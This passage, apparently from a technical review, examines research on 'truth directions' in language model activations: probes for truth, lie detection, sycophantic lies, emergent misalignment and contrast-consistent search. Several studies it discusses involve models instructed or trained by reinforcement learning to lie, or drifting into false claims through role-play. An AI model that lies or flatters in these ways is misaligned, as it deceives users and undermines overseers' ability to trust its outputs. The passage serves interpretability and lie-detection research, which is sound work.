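Yang and colleagues also tracked individual statements. At each layer, they projected the activation onto three directions, which separate true from false statements, honest from lying instructions, and successful from failed lies. A classifier used these projections to predict whether the model was answering honestly, lying, or failing to lie when instructed to. It was right 90% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and 77% of the time on system prompts it hadn't seen in training.

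The failed lies resemble successful lies along the honest–lying direction, so this direction represents the instruction. They resemble honest answers along the success–failure direction, which therefore represents the outcome. The paths start to separate at around layer 9, where the cosine between the truth directions also begins to fall.

The truth directions also moved apart across layers when the model had a reason to lie but no instruction to, for example when acting as a salesperson. A classifier trained on instructed lies was 68% accurate on these cases, and one trained on these cases was 76% accurate on instructed lies.

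The classifier shows that activations contain information about the instruction and the outcome, but fixed directions could supply that information just as well as rotating ones. The same applies to Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, who classify a model's reasoning using only the changes in its activations between layers. Their method outperforms conventional probes on commonsense reasoning, question answering and toxicity detection. But these changes add up to the activation itself, apart from its starting value:

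h₃₂ − h₀ = (h₁ − h₀) + (h₂ − h₁) + … + (h₃₂ − h₃₁)

A method that uses every change in activations between layers has nearly all the information in every layer, which may be enough for it to outperform a probe that uses only one layer. These changes would also be informative if a statement's activations moved steadily along a fixed truth axis.

### Right and wrong continuations

Marín uses "rotation" differently, to mean the angle between the displacement caused by appending a right answer to a query and the displacement caused by appending a wrong answer to the same query. The study has 300 queries, 100 each on financial, medical and transport rules. One query is whether a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, should treat a headache with aspirin or acetaminophen.

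In six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the angle between the two displacements grew with depth, while the average ratio of their lengths stayed within 5.5% of 1. The ratio varied more for individual queries. Marín concludes that the distinction between right and wrong lies mainly in the angle.

This doesn't require a truth direction to rotate. Let c be what the two displacements share and s half the difference between them, so that the displacements are c + s and c − s. If they are equally long, c and s are perpendicular, and the angle θ between the displacements satisfies

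tan(θ/2) = |s| / |c|

Marín's cosines for the middle layers lie between 0.65 and 0.80, which means s is between 33% and 46% as long as c, the shared part. The angle grows whenever s grows relative to c, even if s points the same way in every layer.

The cosine starts at 1.00, which is suspicious. At layer 0 the activation depends only on the token at that position, so two different words should give displacements in different directions. A cosine of 1.00 would make sense if both continuations ended in the same token, such as a full stop. Marín describes the continuations as single tokens, but the examples in the appendix are whole sentences, such as "Drive. You need the car at the car wash." If the models were given sentences like these, the angle reflects every difference between two explanations, not just which answer is right.

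Marín also copied activations, one layer at a time, from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong answer to see whether the model would recover its preference for the right answer. LLaMA-2 13B showed no consistent recovery. In Mistral 7B, recovery on the hardest queries averaged 0.32, where 1 is full recovery, with a standard deviation of 0.96. Marín excluded a third model because it recovered fully at every layer, which looked like a software error.

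With a single appended token, however, copying must produce full recovery at every layer. Everything before that token is identical in the two runs, so copying the token's activation at any layer makes the rest of the computation identical too. The null results therefore suggest that the runs differed in more than one token, or that the copying didn't work as intended. They provide little evidence about whether the model handles truth in one layer or many.

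Marín has no random-word control, so can't tell whether the model rejects the wrong answer or adapts to it. However, converting intermediate activations into word probabilities suggests that it adapts. The model favours whichever answer it has just read, and after a wrong answer, the wrong word becomes up to about 11.5 times as probable as the right one.

### Adding text before a statement

*How Context Shapes Truth* compares the same statement with and without a preceding text, such as a fact-checking article or a film synopsis. It tests four models, using one prompt that instructs them to support the statement and another that instructs them to refute it. A statement's truth vector is the activation when the instructed response is factually right minus the activation when it is wrong.

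The angle between the vectors with and without context changes similarly across layers in all four models. It is close to 90 degrees in early layers, which carry little information about truth, and falls to a minimum in later layers, around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After that it stays level or rises again. Texts that contradict what the model learned in training produce larger angles than texts that agree with it.

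However, these angles don't depend on whether the statements are true. Let x be the activation for supporting a statement minus the activation for refuting it. The truth vector is x for a true statement and −x for a false one. Adding context doesn't change the facts, so the sign is the same in both vectors, and

cos(−x₁, −x₂) = cos(x₁, x₂)

where x₁ is measured with context and x₂ without it. Reversing every truth label would leave each angle exactly as it was. What the study measures is how context changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it.

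Part of that change comes from adding any text at all. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, texts that contradict the model's training produced a final-layer angle 22 degrees larger than a string of random characters did, while descriptions of companies produced one 10 degrees smaller. In the two smallest models, relevant text seldom produced a reliably larger angle than random text unless it contradicted the model's training.

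### Statements that change sides during a conversation

Context can also change where a statement falls on an axis that stays fixed. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes/no questions together with each possible answer, and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". Using logistic regression on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, they fitted an axis that separates factual from non-factual answers. If φ is the score along this axis, the margin for a question is

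φ(factual answer) − φ(non-factual answer)

and a negative margin means that the order is inverted.

In their first test, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and to give the opposite of each real answer. After two examples, the margins for general facts became negative. They suspected that the axis had partly captured which answer was appropriate, so they fitted a new one with opposite-day examples in the training data. This removes much of any component that reverses with the instruction, just as including negated statements removes the polarity-sensitive direction.

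They then replayed two conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one about chakras, in which it ends up describing itself as a god. On the new axis, general facts mostly kept their order, but the order of questions about the conversation's topic inverted.

This combination is evidence against the idea that the whole truth direction rotated. If it had turned by 180 degrees, the general facts would have inverted too. Instead, particular answers moved from one side of the axis to the other, while the axis itself still worked.

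They crossed as the model's answers changed. After the consciousness conversation, the model's accuracy was still 95% on general facts but had fallen from 86% to 36% on questions about consciousness. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0%. The chakra result is more convincing because the right answers about machine consciousness are open to dispute.

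Lampinen and colleagues attribute the changes to role-play rather than to a change in the model's knowledge. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margins swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a model becoming conscious. After an extra exchange in which the model criticised its own claims about chakras, the margins moved part of the way back.

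The effect appeared in the layers where the axis worked at all, which began about a third of the way through the model. It was weaker in a version with 12 billion parameters and almost absent in one with 4 billion. Lampinen and colleagues used a small number of conversations and could repeat only the opposite-day test in another model family.

### Directions before and after fine-tuning

Truth directions can also differ between two versions of a model. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which further training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. They compared this with training a model to speak as a historical figure such as Charles Darwin, using either example answers or a longer process called character training. In each case they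 fitted one truth probe before the training and another after it.

| Model | Training | Layer | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Harmful material | 32 | 0.35 | 70° |
| Qwen 3 8B | Harmful material | 24 | 0.49 | 61° |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Harmful material | 56 | 0.58 | 55° |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Example answers | 30 | 0.97 | 14° |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Example answers | 56 | 0.82 | 35° |
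| Llama 3.3 70B | Character training | 56 | 0.40 | 66° |

Sturgeon and colleagues contrast cosines of 0.35 to 0.58 after harmful training with 0.97 after training on a persona's answers, but the 0.97 comes from layer 30 and the 0.58 from layer 56. At layer 56, the cosine after persona training is 0.82, so the difference is smaller, and character training rotates the direction further than harmful training does. A large rotation is therefore not specific to misalignment.

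The old direction remains useful after the rotation. Sturgeon and colleagues scored false statements that deny historical atrocities on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. Harmful training raised these scores in the three models by 0.41, 0.16 and 0.29 with the new probes, and by a larger 0.53, 0.52 and 0.48 with the original probes. As in the conversations, the statements moved along an axis that the researchers had fitted beforehand.

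The cosines may also overstate how far the truth direction has rotated, because the probes use logistic regression, whose fitted direction also depends on unrelated features. If the training changed those features, the fitted direction would change even if the difference between the average true and false activations still pointed the same way. Repeating the comparison with the difference of means would show how much of the angle remains.

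## The view that there are many truth directions, or none

The accounts so far give a model one truth direction at a time, even if that direction needs a second axis for negation or changes from layer to layer. Ying and colleagues instead propose the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, in which a single layer contains many truth directions at once. Some work for every kind of truth, some for a few kinds and some for only one. Under this hypothesis, a probe trained on one kind of statement finds a blend of general and specific directions. It may fail on another kind even though a general direction exists, or succeed even though there are also specific ones. Transfer between two topics therefore can't show how many directions there are.

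### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues collected statements of five kinds.

| Kind | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

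Ying and colleagues added two datasets about lying. For sycophantic lies, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct first answered science questions on its own, then answered them again for a user who claimed to be an expert and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, the reply counted as a lie. Each lie has an honest counterpart with the same question and user biography, but in which the user prefers the model's original answer. For expectation-inverted lies, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user therefore expects false statements, so they label the true ones as lies.

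Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on, and probes for the five kinds of truth transferred well to one another. On the two lying datasets, these five probes scored about 0.55, barely above chance. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. But a single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe, which Ying and colleagues take as proof that general truth directions exist.

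The AUROC of 0.28 is partly a result of the labels. Training on the expectation-inverted data led the probe to score false statements above true ones, and it still did so for 72% of true–false pairs of ordinary statements. With the labels reversed, its AUROC would be 0.72, so it did learn something about factual truth.

The labels also make the joint probe harder to interpret. Let d be the average activation of true statements minus that of false ones in ordinary data, and d′ the same difference when the prompt asks for dishonesty. A joint probe w that gives honest statements higher scores needs

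w·d > 0 and w·d′ < 0

which is impossible if d and d′ point the same way. The joint direction must therefore include something that reverses with the instruction, such as whether a statement is what the prompt asked for. It is general in the sense that it works on every dataset, but it can't represent factual truth alone.

The probes may also have transferred between the five kinds partly because of a shared cue. A language model wrote all the statements except the ethical ones, and it made many of the false statements by adding "not" or "no" to true ones, so a probe could use negation as a sign of falsehood. This can't be the whole explanation, because the probes also transferred to the ethical data, where the model judges an action with either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong".

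Sycophantic lies were easier to detect before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Probes trained on the non-ethical kinds had an AUROC of 0.74 on these lies in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models, compared with 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change in geometry may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. In two Qwen models, however, the change appeared only when they fitted the probes with a stronger penalty on large weights.

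### Why ordinary cosines fail to predict transfer

Ying and colleagues found that they could predict transfer almost perfectly from a measure they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For two probes w_A and w_B, it is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the test activations, true and false together. If every dimension varied equally and independently, this would be the ordinary cosine. When one probe comes from the training domain and the other from the test domain, a straight line fitted to this measure explains 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98). The ordinary cosine explains 56%.

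Across the test statements, w_AᵀΣw_A is the variance of probe A's scores, and w_AᵀΣw_B is the covariance of its scores with those of probe B. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores, whereas the ordinary cosine compares only their weights.

These can differ in either direction. Suppose the true statements lie at (10, 1) and (10, −1) and the false ones at (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The variance is then 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second.

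| Two probes | Ordinary cosine | Mahalanobis cosine | Their AUROCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0.98 | 1 and 1 |
| (0.3, 1) and (0, 1) | 0.96 | 0.32 | 1 and 0.5 |

The probes in the first row are perpendicular, but both separate the classes perfectly because they differ in a coordinate that hardly varies. The probes in the second row are nearly parallel, but one separates the classes perfectly and the other is useless.

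Real activations have thousands of coordinates like the second one. A probe's weights on these coordinates have little effect on its scores, so training leaves them nearly arbitrary, and two good probes can look perpendicular. In Ying and colleagues' data, the ordinary cosine was near zero both for a pair of domains with a transfer AUROC of 0.99 (definitional to empirical) and for a pair with 0.60 (sycophantic to definitional). Low cosines between logistic regression probes, like those Sturgeon and colleagues measured after harmful training, are therefore weak evidence that the truth direction has moved.

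Ying and colleagues leave the near-perfect fit for future theory to explain, but the correlation accounts for much of it. Suppose probe B is so good that it gives all true statements one score and all false statements another. Suppose also that probe A's scores for the two classes form bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. The correlation between the probes and the AUROC of A are then

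d / √(4 + d²) and Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both depend only on d. With d = 1 they are 0.45 and 0.76, and with d = 2 they are 0.71 and 0.92.

The measure has limited use as a forecast, because probe B has to be trained on labelled statements from the test domain. Anyone who has those labels can measure the AUROC of probe A directly.

### Removing directions to see what remains

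To isolate general and specific directions, Ying and colleagues removed directions from the activations one at a time. They trained a probe on all the datasets, took its direction v with length 1, and replaced every activation h with

h − (v·h)v

which has no component along v. Then they trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. This gave five perpendicular directions that each worked well across the datasets. The first classified between 85% and 100% of statements correctly, depending on the dataset. After removing these and further directions that only some datasets shared, they trained probes on one dataset at a time. Most of the resulting directions were accurate on their own dataset and near chance on the others.

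The number of directions found this way can exceed the number of truth features in the model. In the earlier two-coordinate example of mass-mean probing, truth lies along (1, 0) by construction, but the best classifier uses the direction (1, −1). After that direction is removed, the remaining direction, (1, 1), still has an AUROC of 0.62, so repeated removal finds two perpendicular "truth directions" for one truth feature.

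A second method, LEACE, removes all the linear information about a label in one step. When Ying and colleagues used it to erase one of the five kinds of truth, the accuracy of probes for that kind fell to chance. Retrained probes for the other kinds remained perfect on their own data, but some no longer transferred to kinds they had worked on before. Different transfers failed depending on which kind was erased, which suggests that some directions serve several kinds of truth but not all.

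This is good evidence against every kind of truth sharing exactly the same direction. It is weaker evidence that the directions differ much. LEACE removes only one dimension for a true–false label, so any small consistent difference between two kinds remains, and a probe with 8,192 inputs can use it. That difference may not have anything to do with truth. If the false statements in one dataset are phrased in a similar way, the held-out false statements from that dataset will be too, and a probe that detects the phrasing would look like a truth direction specific to that dataset.

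Steering, or adding a direction to the activations to change the model's output, offers some evidence that the specific directions matter. Ying and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 1,024 factual questions and measured the log probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, since an increase of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by only 1.05. The test also favours directions fitted to factual statements, because its questions are factual. The general direction also covers sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even worse than the general one.

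### An axis for every relation

Vicidomini finds several truth directions even among facts of one kind. The sentences in CounterFact are grouped by relation, such as a person's mother tongue, a place's continent or an athlete's position. Vicidomini took 33 relations with 60 minimal pairs each, fitted a separate truth axis to each relation using the singular value decomposition of the differences within pairs, and computed the cosine between the axes in each of the 528 pairs of axes.

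Axes from two models aren't directly comparable, because the models' activations have different coordinates and often different lengths, but the tables of cosines are. Vicidomini chose the signs of the axes in each model to agree with one another as far as possible, then correlated the tables for all 91 pairs of 14 models. Every correlation was positive. Because each table comes from a limited sample, Vicidomini also corrected for noise:

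corrected agreement = observed agreement / √(r_A r_B)

Here r_A and r_B measure how well tables from the same model agree when they come from different samples. If they are 0.80 and 0.90, two models with identical arrangements would agree at only about 0.85, so an observed agreement of 0.68 becomes 0.80 after correction.

The corrected agreement averages 0.798 and ranges from 0.488 to 0.983. The models' reliabilities lie between 0.764 and 0.917, so the uncorrected average must be roughly 0.7. These figures include only the relations that both models separate with an AUROC above 0.6. For OLMo-2-1B, this leaves 13 of the 33 relations and raises its reliability from 0.586 to 0.905. Models from the same family agree somewhat better (0.861) than models from different families (0.786).

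The shared arrangement might come from the words in the sentences. Vicidomini rejects this explanation, arguing that the relations have no arrangement at layer 0 because all the cosines there equal 1.0000. But every sentence ends with the same full stop, so the two activations in each pair are identical at layer 0. Their difference is zero, which makes the "axes" arbitrary and their cosines uninformative. Agreement at an early layer is a better control, and it averages only 0.03 across the model pairs tested. Attention could still bring the answer words to the full stop in later layers, though, and the relations about languages share many answers.

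One of Vicidomini's results fits this explanation. Without the full stop, the activation contains the answer word. Removing the full stop turned the axis fitted to all relations together by about 62 degrees, but the table of cosines still correlated at 0.775 with the table from sentences with a full stop. An arrangement that depends on the answer words would also persist after this change. Repeating the comparison on relations with no answers in common would test the explanation.

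Whatever the cause, this arrangement is a problem for a single pooled axis. The singular value decomposition gives the most weight to the relation whose differences are most consistent. Suppose all differences have length 1 and every relation has the same number of pairs. A relation whose differences all point along its axis contributes 1 per pair in that direction, while one whose differences lie 60 degrees from its axis contributes cos² 60°, or 0.25. One consistent relation therefore outweighs three noisier ones that share an axis perpendicular to its own.

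Vicidomini found a case like this in the mixture of eight relations whose pooled axis almost coincided with the axis for continents. That axis points against the axes of the language relations, so it would tend to rank false statements about languages above true ones. (These sentences had no full stop, so the names of the continents may have contributed to this result.) A pooled axis therefore depends on the mixture as well as the model, and adding more examples of one relation can change its direction even if the model stays the same.

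### A third kind of statement

All the probes described so far treat a statement as either true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* questions this approach because a model may have no information either way. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad collected true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They added statements about things they had invented, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," and labelled these "neither". They then tested probes on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

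They used conformal prediction to let conventional probes abstain. This method uses held-out data to set cut-offs so that the set of labels it returns contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A statement counted as "neither" if its set contained both "true" and "false" or was empty. The probes still often confidently classified statements about invented things as true or false.

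Their own probe, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), reads every token instead of only the last one. To find a direction for "true", it works in three steps:

1. It treats each sentence as a bag of token activations with one label for the whole bag, and fits a linear classifier that needs only a few tokens in a true sentence to score highly.
2. It marks the highest-scoring tokens in true sentences as positive, but only in the part that settles the matter, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia."
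3. It fits an ordinary linear classifier that separates these tokens from all others.

The same steps give directions for "false" and "neither", and a final regression turns the three scores into probabilities. This probe classified the three kinds of statement better than conventional probes did and transferred better between datasets. A simpler three-way classifier that used only the last token did about as well on the dataset it was trained on. Much of the improvement there therefore comes from having a third class.

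Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood symmetrically. The direction for "true" isn't the exact reverse of the direction for "false", as they argue it would be if the two were opposite ends of one axis. The effective rank of the two directions averages 1.93, on a scale where vectors on a single line have rank 1 and perpendicular vectors of equal length have rank 2. Under the usual definition of effective rank, 1.93 corresponds to an angle of about 120 degrees.

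But a perfectly symmetric arrangement can give the same angle. Put the average true statement at (1, 0), the average false one at (−1, 0) and the average "neither" statement at (0, √3), so that true and false are mirror images. Each direction separates one class from the other two, so its difference of means is

true: (1, 0) − (−0.5, 0.87) = (1.5, −0.87)

false: (−1, 0) − (0.5, 0.87) = (−1.5, −0.87)

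The cosine between the two directions is (−2.25 + 0.75)/3 = −0.5, an angle of 120 degrees. Both directions point away from the third class, so they can't be opposite. The measured angle supports the claim that "neither" statements lie off the true–false axis. It doesn't show any asymmetry between truth and falsehood, and a single axis could still separate true statements from false ones.

It is also unclear what the third signal represents, because a probe could detect that "Staakess" and "Marbate" are strange words without detecting anything about truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names are a stand-in for missing knowledge and need further validation.

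### Changing what counts as true

Fiction helps separate unfamiliar statements from those that merely aren't true of the real world. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues add fictional statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." They label all fiction "neither", whereas Ying and colleagues count a statement as true if it is true within its story. Probes transfer successfully from empirical to fictional truth, which suggests that a probe trained on facts detects something closer to agreement with familiar texts than to truth about the real world.

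Dies and colleagues tested how firmly 21 models separate truth from everything else by changing the definition of "true". They first trained a sAwMIL probe to separate true statements from all others. They then moved one group of "neither" statements to the true side, retrained the probe, and measured the share of true statements it no longer labelled true, which they call the retraction rate. In a matching test of the models' behaviour, they put 100 statements from that group into the prompt and asked the model whether a true statement was true, false or neither.

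The table shows the median retraction rates in the behavioural test.

| Statements in the prompt | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with names spelled like real ones | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented, with names spelled like fictional ones | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional, and true in the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Unfamiliar statements changed the answers more than familiar fiction did, even though neither describes the real world. For the probes, the rate at which a statement's classification changed stayed below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicines and 0.08 for word meanings. The statements whose classification changed were often ambiguous or obscure. One was about Lima in the United States, a real city in Ohio.

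The two tests measure different things, because the prompt changes the model's activations while retraining the probe changes only the labels. A linear probe with thousands of weights may be able to classify a new group of statements as true without reclassifying the old ones, and a probe that failed to fit the new labels would have a retraction rate of zero. The low rates show that retraining barely moves the boundary around ordinary true statements. They don't show that the model would keep affirming those statements under pressure, and the behavioural results suggest that it often wouldn't.

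### The liar paradox

Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction*, argues from logic that no probe can capture truth for every sentence. The argument adapts a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, which says that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a complete definition of its own truth. Let t be a probe that labels any sentence TRUE or FALSE, and consider this sentence:

"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

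If t labels the sentence TRUE, the sentence is wrong about its own score and therefore false. If t labels it FALSE, the sentence is right about its score and therefore true. Either way, the probe mislabels it. Adding an exception for this sentence creates a new probe, which mislabels a corresponding sentence about its own score.

The proof needs only a language that can describe the probe and its output, as English can. It doesn't rely on directions, so it applies equally to curved boundaries, phases and any other method that assigns one of two labels to every sentence. It therefore doesn't favour any of the rival accounts of the geometry. An actual probe gives the sentence a definite label, which makes the sentence definitely true or false, and the probe mislabels it. So the example isn't a paradox, although Jansma presents it as one.

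Jansma considers replacing the two labels with scores from 0 to 1. The ordinary liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", must then have a score x with x = 1 − x, which x = 0.5 satisfies. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" brings the contradiction back, because a score below 0.5 makes the sentence true and a score of 0.5 or more makes it false. The "neither" label doesn't remove the contradiction. If a three-way probe labels the sentence "The probe does not label this sentence true" as "true", the sentence is false, and if the probe labels it "false" or "neither", the sentence is true.

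This argument doesn't limit what a probe can do on ordinary factual statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", whose truth doesn't depend on the probe's score. A table of the right answers would correctly classify any finite list of such statements, but whether a linear probe can do so from a model's activations is an empirical question. Jansma accepts that probes are useful and trained a small one on 120 sentences with Qwen3.5-4B. It classified 94% of 36 new sentences correctly, and its only errors were on arithmetic. It also correctly classified "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone didn't make it fail, but its scores for the paradoxical sentences followed no clear pattern.

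## When a sign flip is real and when it comes from the scoring

If a truth probe has an AUROC of 0.08 on a new set of statements, the model may represent truth with the opposite sign there, which would be an important finding. But the same score can appear because nobody fixed the sign of the axis, because the labels changed meaning between training and testing, or because researchers chose the sign from too little evidence.

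The vectors v and −v lie on the same line through the origin, so they define the same axis. Replacing v with −v turns every score s into −s. This reverses the order of every true–false pair, so

AUROC(−s) = 1 − AUROC(s)

An AUROC of 0.08 means the same degree of separation as 0.92. The two differ only in the orientation bit, the choice of which end of the axis stands for "true". How to read a low AUROC depends on what determined that choice.

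| Case | What set the orientation | What an AUROC near 0 means |
|---|---|---|
| Real inversion | Clear evidence in the training data | The order reverses on the new statements |
| Free sign | Nothing | The same as an AUROC near 1 |
| Changed label | A label that matched truth only in training | The probe may follow that other label |
| Chance sign | A very small difference in the training data | Another sample could have given an AUROC near 1 |

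Vicidomini's AUROC of 0.079 on negated statements is a real inversion, because affirmative statements had already fixed the orientation. A value only slightly below 0.5 would not show this. If the scores are independent and have nothing to do with truth, the AUROC for m true and n false statements has a standard deviation of

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

For 45 true and 45 false statements, the standard deviation of a useless probe's AUROC is √(91/24,300), or 0.061. About one useless probe in 40 would then score below 0.38 by chance.

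### When the label changes its meaning

The simplest case is a dataset with reversed labels, such as Ying and colleagues' expectation-inverted lies, which count true statements as lies. A less obvious case is when two labels agree throughout the training data but differ in the test data.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, designed a game to study this problem. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting the letter.

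On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, so training a probe on these trials with either label produces the same probe. On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so the probe's AUROCs for the two labels must add up to 1.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals on every test trial. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC on rival trials of 0.006 for the truth and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A new probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 for the truth on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had hidden or reversed its representation of the truth.

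The new probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival trials, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe may only be detecting a copy of it. Still, the information was present, and the AUROC of 0.006 was not evidence that the model had lost it.

The labels can agree without an inversion. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth on rival trials. Each probe's two AUROCs add up to 1, but either one can be the higher.

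Vicidomini's inversion on negated statements has the same structure. The inversion is real, but the probe may partly track the polarity-sensitive direction's label, which matches truth only in affirmative sentences.

Refitting a probe for every condition can also create an apparent sign flip. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 different system prompts telling it to deceive rivals, and trained a separate probe on the ally trials for each prompt. The AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. When Jayabahu trained one probe on a reference prompt and applied it unchanged to the other 14, the AUROCs ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged probe 0.986. The activations were the same for both probes, so the apparent reversal came from the fitting.

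### Contrast-consistent search leaves the sign free

Some methods never set an orientation. The best-known is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to find the knowledge stored in a model without labeling any answers as right or wrong, since people may be unable to check the answers of future models.

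In its original form, CCS works on yes–no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?". Its linear probe gives one probability, p⁺, to the question followed by "Yes" and another, p⁻, to the question followed by "No". The loss for each question is the one that Levinstein and Herrmann applied to statements and their negations:

L = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Nothing in this loss says that a high probability means "true". Reversing all the probe's weights, including the constant, turns every p into 1 − p. The first term becomes

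((1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1)² = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)²

which is the same as before. The second becomes min(1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)². If p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1, then 1 − p⁺ is p⁻ and 1 − p⁻ is p⁺, so this term is unchanged too. A probe that gives right answers 0.9 and wrong answers 0.1 has exactly the same loss as one that does the reverse.

When the probabilities don't add up to 1, the original loss differs slightly between the two signs. For example, it is 0.05 for the pair (0.9, 0.2) and 0.02 for the swapped pair (0.1, 0.8). This only favours lower outputs, whatever they stand for. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, removed the bias by changing the second term to

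min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

With this correction the loss is 0.02 for both pairs, and swapping p for 1 − p never changes it.

Somebody therefore has to choose the sign, and evaluators normally use labels to do it. Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and kept the higher accuracy. Most of their test sets had 400 questions. At that size, keeping the higher score raises the expected accuracy of random guessing from 50% to about 52%. This increase is small compared with their main result. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels.

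They also describe a way to choose the sign without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one should be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The group where the probe puts the "and" statements must then be the false group. This depends on the probe classifying compound statements correctly, and even Bürger and colleagues' TTPD often misclassified them. Taking the majority result over many compound statements could correct for random errors, but not for errors that all go the same way.

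### More than one sign can be free

Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that swapping p for 1 − p on any set of questions leaves the total corrected loss unchanged, because each question contributes separately. The loss therefore allows either sign for each question independently. A linear probe can produce only some of these combinations of signs.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with prompts about a character called Alice, who classifies texts by topic. In the examples, she answers correctly except when the text is about a company, when she deliberately answers wrongly. Half the test texts were about companies. They trained 50 CCS probes on activations from the language model Chinchilla-70B, changing only the random starting weights. Almost half of the probes predicted Alice's wrong answers for companies while remaining accurate on other topics.

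The reversal was visible only because they chose the sign using the non-company texts alone. If they had chosen it using all the texts together, these probes would have scored around 50%, the same as guessing. Choosing it separately for each half would have given good accuracy on both and hidden the reversal.

Choosing the right sign can't fix a probe that has learned a feature other than truth. When Farquhar and colleagues ended film-review prompts with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random, many CCS probes learned to tell those two words apart. Such a probe doesn't indicate whether a review is positive, whichever sign it is given.

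### What the polarity-aware version measures

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) extends CCS to pairs of opposing statements, one harmful and one safe, such as a stereotype about women as leaders and a rejection of it. Each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", so a CCS probe produces four values per pair, a⁺ and a⁻ for the safe statement and c⁺ and c⁻ for the harmful one.

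Accepting the safe statement should look like rejecting the harmful one, so a⁺ should be close to c⁻, and a⁻ close to c⁺. Polar consistency measures this:

PC = ½[(a⁺ − c⁻)² + (a⁻ − c⁺)²] × sign(a⁺ − c⁺) × sign(c⁻ − a⁻)

It is near 0 when the values match. It is negative when the "Yes" versions favour one statement and the "No" versions favour the other. Because it is also 0 when all four values are 0.5, Sadiekh and colleagues added a contradiction index:

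CI = a⁺c⁺ + a⁻c⁻

This is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Two of their simulated examples show what the measures leave out.

| Probe favours | a⁺ | a⁻ | c⁺ | c⁻ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
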